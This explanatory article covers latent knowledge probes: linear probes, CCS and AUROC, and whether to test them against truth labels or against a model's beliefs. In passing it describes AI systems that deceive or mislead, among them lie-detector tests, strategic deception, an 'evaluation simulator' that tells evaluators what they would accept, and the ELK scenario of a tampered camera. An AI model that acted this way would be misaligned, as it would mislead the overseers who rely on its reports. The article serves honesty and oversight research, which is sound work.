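# Truth or model belief: choosing the labels that test latent knowledge probes

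## What a latent knowledge probe is and what its labels can mean

A latent knowledge probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answer can be wrong even when the model has the information to give a better one. Testing a probe requires labelled statements, and the labels could record whether each statement is true or whether the model believes it.

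*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 popular psychology myths, such as "Stress is the primary cause of ulcers", asking each model to answer "True" or "False". GPT-4o accepted 24% of the myths, Llama-3.3-70B 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% each. Suppose a model accepts the ulcer myth and sticks to it when someone rewords the question or argues back. A probe reads the model's activations on that sentence and returns a score of 0.9, which means "true". The probe is wrong according to a truth label, which records whether the statement is true in the world, but right according to a belief label, which records whether the model takes the statement to be true.

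Here, "belief" means a stance that a model shows consistently across questions, tasks and challenges. It does not imply consciousness. A belief label always needs a stated procedure behind it, because no reference work records what a model believes. The distinction between truth and belief matters little for a statement like "Paris is in France", which is true and which any capable model accepts. Most early work on probes used statements of this kind.

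### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which a probe takes as input. In a large model, each list is thousands of numbers long.

Researchers have to choose which of the model's activations a probe reads. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, then the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the claim true. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, including the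 full stop, so for the 13-billion-parameter model they read the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

A linear probe turns the chosen activation into a score with one formula:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For a toy activation of two numbers, x = (1.5, 0.8), with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the total is 2.2 and the score is about 0.90. The weights also define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation in that direction raises the score, which is why papers call it a "truth direction".

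There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels on a set of training statements. The difference-in-means method sets w to the average activation of the true training statements minus that of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate in the larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they also shifted the activations of false Spanish translations along directions learned from statements about cities. The difference-in-means direction moved the model's output 77% of the way to its output on true translations, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. This is some evidence that the model uses the difference-in-means direction when it classifies a statement as true or false, which accuracy alone can't establish.

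The probe is restricted to a linear formula because a more flexible classifier might compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains that a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary can separate the two classes in activation space, which the field treats as the standard test of whether a model has encoded a feature.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one possible explanation for why a model would represent truth linearly. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear beside other true statements and false ones beside false. Tracking whether the surrounding statements were true or false helped the model predict what came next. It first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones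 linearly. If large models learn the same way, one might guess that a myth that usually appears in otherwise accurate text would be represented as true.

A probe score of 0.9 does not mean that the model is 90% sure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 without making it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot tell the classes apart.

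### Testing the probe

Probes have enough weights to memorize their training data, so researchers hold some statements back for testing. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a random 80% of a dataset and kept the other 20%, which covered the same topic, for testing.

Accuracy, the share of test items on the correct side of a threshold, is the simplest summary of a probe's performance. Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positive items score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative items score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative items above positive ones, and at 0 it separates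 the classes perfectly but with the sign reversed. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but someone must still choose the labels that determine which items count as positive.

### Contrast pairs and CCS

The methods so far learn from labelled statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. The motivation is that humans can't label questions that are too hard for them. CCS uses contrast pairs, which present the same question or statement once as true and once as false, so that exactly one version is correct. An example is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

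The two halves also differ in a boring way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" half and did the same for "No". They then searched for a linear probe that makes the following loss small, averaged over all pairs, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its scores for the two halves:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

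The first term, consistency, penalizes the two scores for not adding up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term, confidence, penalizes the smaller score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues computed accuracy with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher figure, so they did use the dataset's answers at that last step. The loss is also not defined in terms of truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) summarize critics who argue that other features can satisfy it too, such as how commonly people hold a belief.

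### Where the practice came from

Burns and colleagues described their aim as "discovering what language models know, distinct from what they say", but they formally defined the problem as answering each yes-no question correctly. They scored CCS against the answers supplied with ten existing datasets, which covered tasks such as movie-review sentiment, topic classification and reading comprehension. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular words, and a logistic regression trained on the labels reached 83.7%.

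"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests CCS against truth labels, or at least dataset labels, but discusses the results in terms of knowledge. When CCS got an item wrong, the probe might have misread the model, or the model might not have known the answer. The accuracy figure counts both as the same error. The paper lists part of this problem as a limitation, saying that the method needs a model that can evaluate the truth of an input and is actually doing so.

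Marks and Tegmark explicitly wanted techniques that determine whether a model *believes* a statement. They also labelled statements by truth, but they chose simple, uncontroversial ones that their models were very likely to understand, so that truth and belief should rarely differ. One example is the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." For city locations, they kept only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognized countries. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation items by hand and deleted the ambiguous ones.

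They had a sensible reason, which was to study how a model represents truth separately from how much it knows. If the model knows every item, the truth labels and belief labels are identical, so either set can be used. But the results then can't show whether the probe follows truth or belief. Marks and Tegmark conceded a related limitation, that their simple statements could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

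"The Geometry of Truth" did separate truth from the plausibility of the text, which a probe could detect instead. In statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the most likely continuation makes the sentence false. Across the paper's negated city statements, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave the text. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on such datasets, so a probe that does well on them must detect something besides plausibility. Separating truth from the model's belief similarly requires statements about which the model is mistaken.

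*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an idea of how rare those are in the curated data. It covers 15 open-weight models, run on four of Marks and Tegmark's topic files and on other benchmarks. Among the curated statements that two models both accepted, less than 3% were false. The share was 8% to 37% for the models' own answers on three datasets that Burns and colleagues had also used (RTE, BoolQ and IMDB). These shared errors don't give any single model's error rate, and an error in an answer need not be a false belief. Still, the gap suggests that Burns and colleagues' datasets leave the labels far more room to differ than the curated ones do.

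Current work often deliberately restricts its tests to questions on which the model's belief agrees with the truth. For a test of lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter filter that samples five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role, treats a consistent answer as the model's "default belief", and discards any question where that answer differs from the truth. Both filters suit a study of models that contradict what they know, but they remove the questions on which the model is sincerely wrong.

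### The candidate labels

Labels could also represent the model's answer, rather than truth or belief. Suppose we tell the model that accepts the ulcer myth to answer every question incorrectly. It replies "False", which happens to be the right answer.

| Label | What it records | Ulcer statement | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth label | Whether the statement is true in the world | False | Reference works, experts, dataset answers |
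| Belief label | Whether the model takes the statement to be true | True | A stated procedure, such as repeated questions and challenges |
| Popular belief | Whether many people think the statement is true | True | Surveys or historical records of a named population |
| Answer label | What the model says, or is told or trained to say | False | The model's output, or the instruction it received |

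A tester who wants a probe to answer hard questions needs the first row. Testing for honesty requires labels that record what the system believes, because *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty in terms of whether a system accurately reports its own beliefs.

Popular belief varies by population and time. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses falsehoods that people of a past era believed, and reports that a probe separating era-believed from era-false statements pointed almost at right angles to the truth probe. So a model can represent what people believe separately from what is true, and a careless test could give a high score to a probe that reads popular belief instead of truth.

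The belief row may also need a third value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Its truth label is "false", but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no belief either way. They argue for classifying statements as true, false or neither, and say that earlier work wrongly assumed truth labels accurately reflect what a model knows.

A probe's name doesn't reliably show which kind of label a paper used. Schouten and colleagues call their classifiers "belief probes", though they fit some of them to ordinary truth labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) builds a "truthfulness probe" from labelled statements and presents it as a way to tell whether the model "believes" a new statement.

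### Generalization tests

A probe that works on held-out city statements may have learned something specific to cities. To check for this, researchers run a generalization test, in which they train the probe on one set of topics or contexts and score it on another. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") and tested them on Spanish vocabulary, where the probes for the two larger models scored above 95%.

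That is a big change in subject matter, but labels for truth and for the model's belief would still agree, because the models likely knew both the numbers and the vocabulary. A probe would have passed whether it followed truth, the model's belief or popular belief.

Changing the context can separate some of the labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In other tests, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. To compare contexts, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring a frozen probe, which is trained once and applied unchanged, and reporting its score beside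 those of any probes refitted for each context. A refitted probe can learn a new direction in each context, so its score doesn't show whether the original direction still works.

Mallen and colleagues also noticed an ambiguity in their training data. On Alice's prompts, the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe that fits them perfectly may have learned to predict either one. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts can show which it learned, because there the two answers differ.

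## Deciding whether truth or belief is the right label

Testing on Bob's prompts can show whether a probe follows the correct answer or the model's output, but not which label should count as correct when the model's belief is false. Researchers describe the probe's target as either the truth or the model's belief, and the two differ only in those cases.

Mallen and colleagues look for patterns in activations that "robustly track the true state of the world", even when nobody trusts the model's output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem earlier, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in terms of what the AI knows. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show afterwards, and some actions would make the camera show a convincing picture of the diamond after it is gone. To predict that picture, the AI must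 have worked out that something would interfere with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the AI's internal computation, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts what the AI has worked out into an answer in human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both answer correctly on easy cases, where the person is right. Christiano and colleagues want the direct translator, and their formal goal is for the AI never to give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

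Friedl and colleagues also refer to the AI's own view, defining the problem as finding a training strategy that produces a capable AI which honestly reports its beliefs. Both kinds of statement come from within one research group, EleutherAI. Mallen is affiliated with the group, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* introduces the problem as a lack of "surefire ways to understand the beliefs of models".

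Truth labels and belief labels agree as long as the AI is right, and Mallen and colleagues explicitly assume a knowledgeable AI. Christiano and colleagues mention a case where the labels differ. A human operator tampers with the camera and then labels the resulting video correctly, but the tampering fools the AI. A truth label then penalizes the direct translator for honestly reporting what the AI has concluded, which is the behaviour Christiano and colleagues want.

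### The case for truth labels

The practical argument for truth labels is that other people can check them. Two testers who look up the cause of ulcers should arrive at the same label, and they can reuse it for every model. Belief labels need fresh work for each model and perhaps for each prompt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this identity and took that as a sign that the prompt had changed its belief. Another tester might label the same answers as lies, but both testers would agree on the truth label, since the model was Gemini.

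The choice of label also depends on what users want, which is usually a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-no questions, gets 80 right and believes all its answers. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will agree with every answer, so it will catch none of the 20 errors. A probe that is also right on 80 questions, but whose mistakes are independent of the model's, will contradict the model on about 16 of the 20 wrong answers and about 16 of the 80 right ones. A person would then have about 32 answers to check instead of 100, and would find about 16 of the 20 errors. Mallen and colleagues make the general point that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, provided that its errors are decorrelated from those sources' errors.

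The checking argument is weaker for hard questions. Mallen and colleagues concede that experiments aren't practical in domains where human experts struggle, because there would be no ground truth to measure against. Those domains are the main reason to elicit latent knowledge.

Mistaken labels do more harm in training than in testing. If human labellers make systematic mistakes, a human simulator can copy them and fit the training data better than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which training might need a billion examples without a single error. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a human is confident that an alternative is better, or rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. In a test of 1,000 items, by contrast, one wrong label changes the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A misconception shared by the labellers is more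 serious, because it would affect many items and reward a probe for following popular belief.

### The case for belief labels

A probe reads only a model's activations, so it can't be expected to report a fact the model never learned. Smith and colleagues, for example, would not expect a detector to notice when a model answers wrongly about an event after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A tester who scores a probe against truth labels on such questions counts gaps in the model's knowledge as errors by the probe.

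This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can have information about a fact without believing it. A model that accepts the ulcer myth might also encode that doctors treat many ulcers with antibiotics. A probe trained on truth labels could use that information to score the myth as false. A belief label would count this as an error, even though the probe's answer would help a patient more than the model's. Burns and colleagues' CCS probes were more accurate on average than their models' answers, but that doesn't prove the probes were more accurate than the models' beliefs, since those beliefs might also have been more accurate than the answers.

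The stronger argument comes from lies, which depend on what the speaker believes. Smith and colleagues distinguish absolute falsehoods, which are objectively wrong, from known falsehoods, where the model believes X but says not-X. They argue that a falsehood detector should target only the known ones, because a model can be mistaken. The term "known falsehood" is slightly misleading, because a model that accepts the ulcer myth but denies it on instruction fits their definition even though its denial is true.

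One objection to using belief as the label is that a tester can't look up a model's beliefs and may not be able to say what would count as one. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The model might know that the answer is wrong, or training might have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Christiano and colleagues start from clear cases rather than a formal definition of knowledge. They list features that together would be strong evidence that an AI knew a better answer. For example, the question should concern something concrete in the world, and the AI should understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the AI's computation should also correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation should be part of the reason the AI performs well. They leave the decision to human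 judgement when the signs are mixed.

Labeling only the clear cases is a reasonable way to start, and it lets testers use belief labels without first settling on a theory of belief. But it leaves gaps in the test, because testers must drop the unclear cases or mark them as "neither". Those cases may well include many of the hard questions on which people most want help.

### What "knowledge" leaves out

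The word "knowledge" can hide the choice between the two labels. In its usual sense it is factive, which means that nobody can know something false. Belief doesn't require truth, as Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Belief in the Machine*. Someone can believe that cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, but they can't know it, because it isn't true.

This rule limits a test of knowledge to statements that the model judges correctly. The model can know that "Paris is in France" is true if it accepts the statement, and that "Paris is in Italy" is false if it rejects it. If the model accepts the ulcer myth, its belief is false and can't be knowledge, so the test leaves the myth out. The test also leaves out any true statement that the model rejects, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statement about Bissau if the model has no belief either way.

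The remaining items are exactly those on which truth labels and belief labels agree, so the disagreement set (the test items on which two candidate labels differ) is empty. A test of knowledge therefore has the same limitation as Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and Cooney and colleagues' filtered trivia questions.

Even with this restriction, the tester still has to find out what the model believes, because deciding which items to keep requires both labels. Asking the model directly whether it "knows" something may not help. Suzgun and colleagues tested 15 models with 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and found that the models didn't robustly grasp that knowledge requires truth.

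### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues define both targets formally. They represent the world as a causal diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and give the AI a diagram of its own that may be wrong. Suppose someone asks the AI for the value of a variable Y, such as yesterday's weather:

- The answer y is **truthful** if Y = y in the actual world.
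- The answer y is **honest** if Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ.

Here o is what the AI observes and Pr_A is probability according to the AI's own diagram. An honest answer is therefore the AI's best guess. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, the honest answer is "sunshine", which is untruthful if the day was foggy. Under this definition an AI always has at least one honest answer. At 50-50, either answer is honest, so anyone who wants a "neither" label has to add a rule for it, such as a minimum probability.

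A football referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose one referee relies on linesmen who are right about offside 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he honestly repeats their mistake, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too, but his error comes from a bad model of the world rather than from missing information.

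Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions, which together rule out both kinds of error. First, the AI must be "in a position to correctly guess", which means that its observations always single out one most likely answer, and that this answer is almost always the true one. They show that this is equivalent to the observations giving the true answer a probability of 1 in the actual world. Second, the AI must be capable enough.

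The capability condition relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose the AI's regret, the expected reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy, stays below δ across a wide range of changes to the environment. Then the AI's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant. The real probability of the true answer is 1, so the AI assigns that answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below 1/2, the true answer is the AI's best guess, and an honest AI will give it.

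The proof also assumes that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes, and that its answers affect nothing in the world except its own reward. The result holds for "almost all" environments of this kind.

Capability alone isn't enough to make truth and belief labels agree. A model with an excellent understanding of politics may still not know who won an election after its cutoff, because it lacks the evidence, like the referee with fallible linesmen. Errors on the psychology myths that Koopman and Zuccon tested look more like the suspicious referee's error, since corrections of popular myths are widely available. Better models may remove many errors of that kind, but they won't make the two labels agree on questions for which the model lacks the evidence.

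The referee example also shows that training labels and test labels are separate choices. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match and rewards the referee for being right. His best policy is to honestly say what he thinks most likely, even though the reward depends on truth. Similarly, a probe fitted to truth labels may learn to read the model's belief if that belief is the best guide to truth in the activations, although a probe isn't an agent seeking reward. A researcher can therefore reasonably train a probe on truth labels and test it on belief labels.

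### What the impossibility theorem covers

The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is narrower than the title and concerns training an AI by giving feedback on its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would take to be true, instead of an honest AI. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform optimally in training.

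Their example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The AI earns the same reward for predicting whether the code works as for predicting the engineer's verdict, until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that the AI will be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Every AI that performs optimally in training will then answer the affected questions dishonestly.

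Neither result applies to probing, because a probe uses the model's activations as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work get feedback from interpretability methods. Christiano and colleagues had earlier concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, and considered penalizing reporters for complexity or computation time.

Probes do face a similar ambiguity. If human labellers are right about every training statement, a probe that follows truth and a probe that follows the labellers' opinions will fit the training data equally well. The theorem doesn't determine which one a researcher will get. To find out, the researcher needs test items that the labellers, or people like them, get wrong.

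### Matching the label to the use

**Catching factual errors.** A hospital that wants to flag false medical claims in a model's answers should test its probe with truth labels. If the model believes the ulcer myth, a probe that reports this belief gives no warning. When the probe misses an error, belief labels can help show whether it misread the model's belief or correctly read a mistaken one. A misreading is a reason to improve the probe, but if the belief is mistaken, it may be better to give the model a reliable source to consult.

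**Catching lies.** This use needs belief labels, which the tester compares with what the model said. The ulcer statement gives four cases:

| Model takes the myth to be | Model answers | Factual error? | Contradicts its belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | Yes | No |
| True | "False" | No | Yes |
| False | "True" | Yes | Yes |
| False | "False" | No | No |

Truth labels give the wrong result in the first two rows. They would count a perfect lie detector as missing a lie when the model is sincerely mistaken, and as raising a false alarm when the model contradicts its belief and happens to be right. They give the right result in the last two rows, where the model's belief is correct, so they can stand in for belief labels after a filter like Cooney and colleagues'. But passing such a test doesn't show that a detector avoids flagging honest mistakes.

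According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, a model's internals are useful here because monitors restricted to text can't access knowledge that the model holds but doesn't express. But Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model playing a character might contradict its own beliefs with no such aim, so a detector of strategic deception needs labels for intent as well as belief.

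**Learning facts that humans can't check.** Here the user wants the truth but has no truth labels for the questions that matter. The nearest substitute is "sandwiching", which Mallen and colleagues adopt from earlier work. People with less expertise try to elicit answers from the model, while experts hold back the correct answers for scoring. Scoring the probe against the experts' labels then tests whether it helps on questions that its builders couldn't have labelled.

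To rely on the probe for questions the experts can't check, the user also needs the probe to follow the model's belief rather than what a human would say, and needs that belief to be correct. Testing the first requirement calls for belief labels on items where the model and typical human labellers disagree. Even a perfect belief probe can't test the second, which depends on the model. For that, Friedl and colleagues' conditions suggest checking whether the model had enough evidence and whether it is good enough at using it. A high truth score on checkable questions doesn't show that either requirement is met.

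Belief labels best fit research on how a model represents truth, because that research studies the model's own distinction between true and false. If the model accepts the ulcer myth, we would expect its internal representation to group the myth with true statements. For simple facts like those of Marks and Tegmark, truth labels are an adequate substitute and take little effort to obtain.

Mistaken items are worth scoring with both labels. If a probe gets the ulcer statement right by the truth label while the model consistently accepts the myth, the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use in its judgement. No label can establish that alone, because the probe may have combined clues that the model never brings together. Researchers would also need to change the activations along the probe's direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, and see whether the model's answers change.

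| Use | Main test label | What to check as well | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching factual errors | Truth | Belief labels on the errors that the probe misses | Trusting a probe that repeats the model's sincere mistakes |
| Catching lies | Belief, compared with the model's answer | Honest mistakes, and intent if the target is deception | Counting every false answer as a lie |
| Learning facts that humans can't check | Truth, on hard questions that experts can answer | Belief labels where the model and typical labellers disagree, and the model's own reliability | Taking an accurate reading of the model's belief as proof that the belief is true |
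| Studying how a model represents truth | Belief, or truth on facts the model clearly knows | Both labels on items where the model is mistaken, and the effect of changing activations | Claiming that a direction follows truth rather than belief when the labels never differ |

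## How the two labels change a probe's score

The model is wrong about few of the statements in an ordinary test set, so a probe gets similar scores under truth labels and belief labels even if it clearly follows only one of them.

### Accuracy under each label

Assume for now that every statement is either true or false and that the model either accepts or rejects it. Three numbers then determine a probe's accuracy under both labels:

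- **d** is the share of test statements in the disagreement set, where the truth label and the belief label differ.
- **a** is the probe's accuracy on the remaining statements, where the labels agree.
- **b** is the probe's accuracy on the disagreement set, according to the truth labels.

On the disagreement set, the probe's verdict must match exactly one of the two labels. Its accuracy there according to the belief labels is therefore 1 − b. Weighting each part of the test by its size gives:

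truth accuracy = (1 − d)a + db

belief accuracy = (1 − d)a + d(1 − b)

truth accuracy − belief accuracy = d(2b − 1)

The statements on which the labels agree cancel out of the difference, which can never be larger than d.

In a made-up example, two probes classify 1,000 statements. Each is right on 95% of the statements where the two labels agree (a = 0.95). On the disagreement set, the truth-following probe matches the truth label 90% of the time (b = 0.9) and the belief-following probe matches it 10% of the time (b = 0.1).

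| Size of disagreement set | Probe | Truth accuracy | Belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 statements (d = 5%) | Truth-following | 94.75% | 90.75% |
| 50 statements (d = 5%) | Belief-following | 90.75% | 94.75% |
| 500 statements (d = 50%) | Truth-following | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| 500 statements (d = 50%) | Belief-following | 52.5% | 92.5% |

When the two labels disagree on 50 statements, each probe's two scores differ by only 4 points, even though the probes classify most of those statements differently. The difference grows to 40 points when the labels disagree on 500 statements.

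Most papers report only truth accuracy, but pooled truth accuracy on an ordinary test set can't show which label a probe follows. A score of 90.75% could come from the belief-following probe or from a slightly worse truth-following probe that is right on 90.75% of both kinds of statement. A tester who has both pooled accuracies and knows d can solve for b, but scoring the disagreement set separately and reporting b is simpler.

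### Scoring the disagreement set separately

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran into the same problem with a different pair of labels. They wanted to know whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its own answers that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, some on that model's own activations and others on a second model's.

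The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On the full test sets, probes on the second model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own activations in most comparisons. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons. They found no such advantage in maths.

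They trained the probes on unfiltered data and filtered only the test questions. On a disagreement set, the two labels are exact opposites, so a probe trained only on that set could learn one label by reading the other and reversing it. A "truth probe" trained only on statements the model gets wrong could likewise succeed by reading the model's belief and reversing it.

A disagreement set should also contain both false statements that the model accepts and true statements that it rejects. A list of popular myths contains only false statements. On such a list, a broken probe that calls everything true scores 0% by the truth labels and 100% by the belief labels, the same as a probe that reads belief perfectly. With true statements that the model rejects, the tester can tell the two probes apart, provided accuracy is reported separately for each kind of statement.

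Scores on a disagreement set may be lower for reasons unrelated to the choice of label. Ashuach and colleagues found much lower AUROCs on such sets than on their full test sets, and suggest that models are less certain about questions they disagree on. A truth accuracy near 50% could therefore mean that the statements are hard for any probe, rather than that the probe tracks something other than truth or the model's belief.

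### AUROC and the complement rule

AUROC counts the pairs in which a positive item scores higher than a negative one. On the disagreement set, every item that is positive under the truth label is negative under the belief label, and vice versa. Switching labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so:

truth AUROC + belief AUROC = 1

On the disagreement set, a probe's truth AUROC and belief AUROC sum to 1, so a probe with a truth AUROC of 0.2 must have a belief AUROC of 0.8. Tied scores count as half a pair under either label, so they don't break this rule. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the rule follows from the labels alone, which makes it a useful check for bugs in the scoring code but not a finding about the model. Experiments with models told or trained to answer falsely rely heavily on this rule.

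The rule fails once the test also includes statements on which the labels agree. Take four invented statements:

| Statement | Truth label | Belief label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the model accepts it | True | True | 0.9 |
| False, but the model accepts it | False | True | 0.7 |
| True, but the model rejects it | True | False | 0.3 |
| False, and the model rejects it | False | False | 0.1 |

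This probe ranks the statements perfectly by belief, so its belief AUROC is 1. It puts three of the four pairs in the right order by the truth labels, so its truth AUROC is 0.75, and the two scores add up to 1.75. On the middle two statements alone, the truth AUROC is 0 and the belief AUROC is 1.

How high can a belief-reading probe's truth AUROC be on an ordinary test set? Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a formula for the effect of flipping a random share p of the labels when the two classes are equally large:

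new AUROC = (1 − 2p) × old AUROC + p

If we treat the truth labels as belief labels with 5% flipped, a probe that reads belief perfectly has a truth AUROC of 0.95. Most researchers would be pleased with that score for a truth probe. The formula is only approximate here because a model's mistakes aren't random. Ielanskyi and colleagues assume that a pair with one flipped label is in the right order half the time, but in the four-statement example every such pair was in the right order.

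Mallen and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by computing AUROC only on examples where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. A score of 1 then means full alignment with Alice's correct answers, and 0 means full alignment with Bob's errors. They left out one dataset because all its remaining examples had the same label, and AUROC needs both classes.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of truth against belief. Lu had four models answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu built a direction from the average difference between correct and incorrect answers in one subject, without using the models' judgements, and tested it on the other subject. On answers where correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, the direction more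 often than not scored wrong answers the model had judged correct above correct answers it had judged wrong. The AUROC for the model's judgement was between 0.567 and 0.874 in all eight tests. Because the two labels are opposite on these answers, the AUROC for correctness was one minus these values, between 0.126 and 0.433, which is below chance even though the direction was built only from truth labels.

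One yes-no question is weak evidence of belief, and Lu notes that the model's judgement might reflect commitment to an answer it had already given. Lu kept only questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and for which it had confidently judged both answers. Conflicts made up roughly 25% to 45% of the retained answers, but this range can't be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use.

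### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels distort a probe's score far more on a disagreement set than on a full test. Suppose a tester has 2,000 statements and the model is mistaken about 5% of them, or 100. The truth labels are all correct, but 5% of the belief labels, chosen at random, are wrong.

- Of the 100 statements on which truth and belief really differ, 95 get the right belief label and enter the disagreement set. The other 5 look like agreements.
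- Of the 1,900 statements on which truth and belief really agree, 95 get the wrong belief label and also enter the disagreement set.

Half of the 190 disagreements the tester sees are spurious. A probe that reads the model's belief perfectly will match the belief label on the 95 real disagreements and contradict it on the 95 spurious ones, so it scores 50%. The tester might then conclude that the probe follows neither label. On the full set of 2,000 statements, the same 95 label errors would have lowered its score by only about 5 points.

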